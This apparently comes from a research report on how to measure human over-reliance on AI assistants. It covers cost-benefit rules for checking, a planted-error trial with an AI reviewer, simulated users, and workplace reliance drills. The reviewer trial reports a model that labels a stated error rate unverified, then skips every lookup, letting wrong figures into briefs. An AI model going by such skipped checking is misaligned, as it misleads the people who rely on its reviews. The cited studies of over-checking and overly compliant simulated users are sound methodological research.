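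A check that finds nothing may still have been worth making, because the user could not have known the result in advance. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, use a better rule than judging a check by its result. They call a check unnecessary if its expected benefit was less than its cost. They gave seven AI models 324 scenarios and asked them to decide whether to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 units but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, and six of the seven models chose it. Researchers can apply the same rule to people if they know the error rates among flagged and unflagged answers, the time a check takes and the loss from a missed error.

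Researchers should report checking time and final quality together. Lijo recommends that someone who doesn't know which condition a participant was in audit the finished work, and that researchers report how much time a missed error would have to lose for the extra checking to break even. For example, if a signal adds 50 minutes of checking per 1,000 answers and keeps four errors out of the finished briefs, it is worthwhile if a missed error loses more than 12.5 minutes. An audit that overlooks the same share of errors in every group will make the signal look less effective than it is, but can't show a benefit where there is none.

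*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) offers a measure that takes less work. It multiplies the share of a model's confidently worded answers that are wrong by the share of confidently worded answers that people rely on. For Llama-3.1-8b, this predicts that people would rely on wrong answers about 40 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that people accept confident wrong answers as readily as confident right ones. It also uses one reliance rate for everyone, so it would not detect any change in reliance over a long run.

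### Lijo's test with an AI reviewer

Lijo has tried part of such an experiment with an AI model in place of people. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs with nine figures about three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the drafts and could look up one line of a filing at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. Looking up all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts had an error.

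In one comparison, the true error rate was 30 per cent. When Lijo told the reviewer this, no wrong figures got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 per cent, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews and missed 9 of the 12 planted errors, so 22.5 per cent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the times given in its instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

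Warning the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified but then checked nothing, and 17.5 per cent of briefs still went out with a wrong figure.

This fits Lijo's prediction that misplaced trust makes work faster and worse, but it shows little about people. The reviewer could see the costs and did the arithmetic. A rate of 3 per cent is below the 4.5 per cent threshold, so skipping the full check followed from what Lijo had told it. Each review was also a separate session, so the reviewer had no run of correct answers to learn from and no chance to get tired. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, whereas people sometimes look at contrary evidence without taking it in.

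The experiment is more useful as a trial of the method. Haiku made no errors in 140 briefs, so without planted errors the reviewer would have had nothing to catch. When the reviewer made at least one lookup, it caught 89 per cent of the figures that belonged to another company, but only 44 to 67 per cent of other kinds of error, such as figures from the wrong period. A test with people should use the kinds of error that the assistant makes, in realistic proportions. Otherwise, the catch rate will depend on which errors the researchers choose to plant.

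### Can simulated users replace people?

Researchers increasingly test assistants on simulated users, language models that play the part of a person. If these simulated users behaved like people, they would make a 200-answer experiment far cheaper.

In Rel-A.I., a benchmark Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, people see the beginning of an AI's answer and say whether they would rely on the rest or look the answer up themselves. Depending on the subject, the 50 participants relied on strongly worded answers 83 to 90 per cent of the time, and on answers that expressed doubt 6 to 15 per cent of the time. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) put the same questions to open models. Mistral Small came closest to the human results, but differed from them by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its reliance rate for strongly worded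 answers about college mathematics was 43 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for people.

A simulated user could show which conditions raise or lower reliance even if it is wrong about the overall level. Mistral Small did this poorly when Wang and Hu compared subjects such as mathematics and law. Its average error on the differences between subjects was 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give an error of 3.5 points. They tested no frontier model, so a stronger model might do better.

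However, more capable models are not reliably more lifelike. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who dealt with a customer-service agent. On a scale of human likeness from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulated users were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting, which is a serious flaw in a test that counts objections.

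The choice of simulator can also change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users understated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

Chang and colleagues found that an untrained simulator could not reproduce people's mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do with a chatbot. Training it on real conversations raised the correlation between simulated and human accuracy on new questions from about 0.4 to about 0.64. A simulator of complacency would need similar data from people who had been through long runs of correct answers, which the proposed experiment would collect.

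Some models may be too good at checking to stand in for people, because a simulated user has to miss the errors that people miss. In Chu and Huang's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages 97 per cent of the time. For now, simulated users are better suited to finding faults in an experiment's software and instructions than to predicting its result.

### Planting errors in real work

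Volunteers in an experiment know that someone is studying them. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose planting mistakes in the AI advice that employees get during ordinary work. They compare these "reliance drills" to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff.

An unannounced drill gives the most realistic result, but somebody may act on the false advice before the organisers can stop them. Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in settings such as nuclear command, and suggest letting some doctors suspend drills when the risk seems too high. After each drill, the organisers should check for harm and explain to the user what happened.

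It is safer still to make sure that a missed error has no effect, as Anthropic did with the fake command in its experiment. An employer could hold an email for a minute after the user presses send, and reveal the planted error before the email goes out. If the work is too urgent for a delay, it is better to run the drill in a training session.

Consent is harder to arrange at work than in a laboratory. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception and that they would get a full explanation afterwards. An employer could tell staff that it will occasionally plant errors, without saying when. The announcement may make people more careful, so the measured catch rate could be higher than it was before. That seems acceptable if it avoids deceiving people who can't easily refuse to take part.

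Drills are a poor way to judge individuals. Hunter and colleagues would pass someone who reports every planted mistake, and flag anyone who misses one as potentially over-reliant. But someone who catches 90 per cent of errors has a 41 per cent chance of missing at least one of five planted mistakes. By their definition, a miss also shows over-reliance only if the person would have done better without the AI. They acknowledge that drills could make staff anxious, too suspicious of good advice, or inclined to use AI tools their employer doesn't monitor. Reporting catch rates only for whole teams would probably reduce the anxiety, and would give more reliable figures.

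Employers might need fewer drills if they also use ordinary usage logs. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links five patterns in how people use a chatbot to measured overreliance, as a first step towards detecting it in real time. An employer would still need to plant some errors to find out whether the same patterns predict missed errors among its own staff.

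### Testing again after people get used to a signal

People who notice a flag in the first week may have stopped noticing it by the sixth month. To measure this, researchers could randomly assign each user to get a planted error in the first, third or sixth month. Each person should get only one, because learning about it afterwards will change how they check. If people catch half of the flagged errors in the first month, researchers would need 167 people with a flagged planted error in that month, and another 167 in the sixth, to detect a fall to 35 per cent.

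Some users should go without the signal for the whole period. Otherwise the researchers might mistake the effects of a change in the assistant or the workload for users getting used to the signal.

A new version of the assistant needs another test, even if its flags look the same, because a lower error rate can make more of the flags needless. Developers can first measure the new version's needless flags and unflagged errors without involving users. If either has changed much, they need to repeat the test with users.
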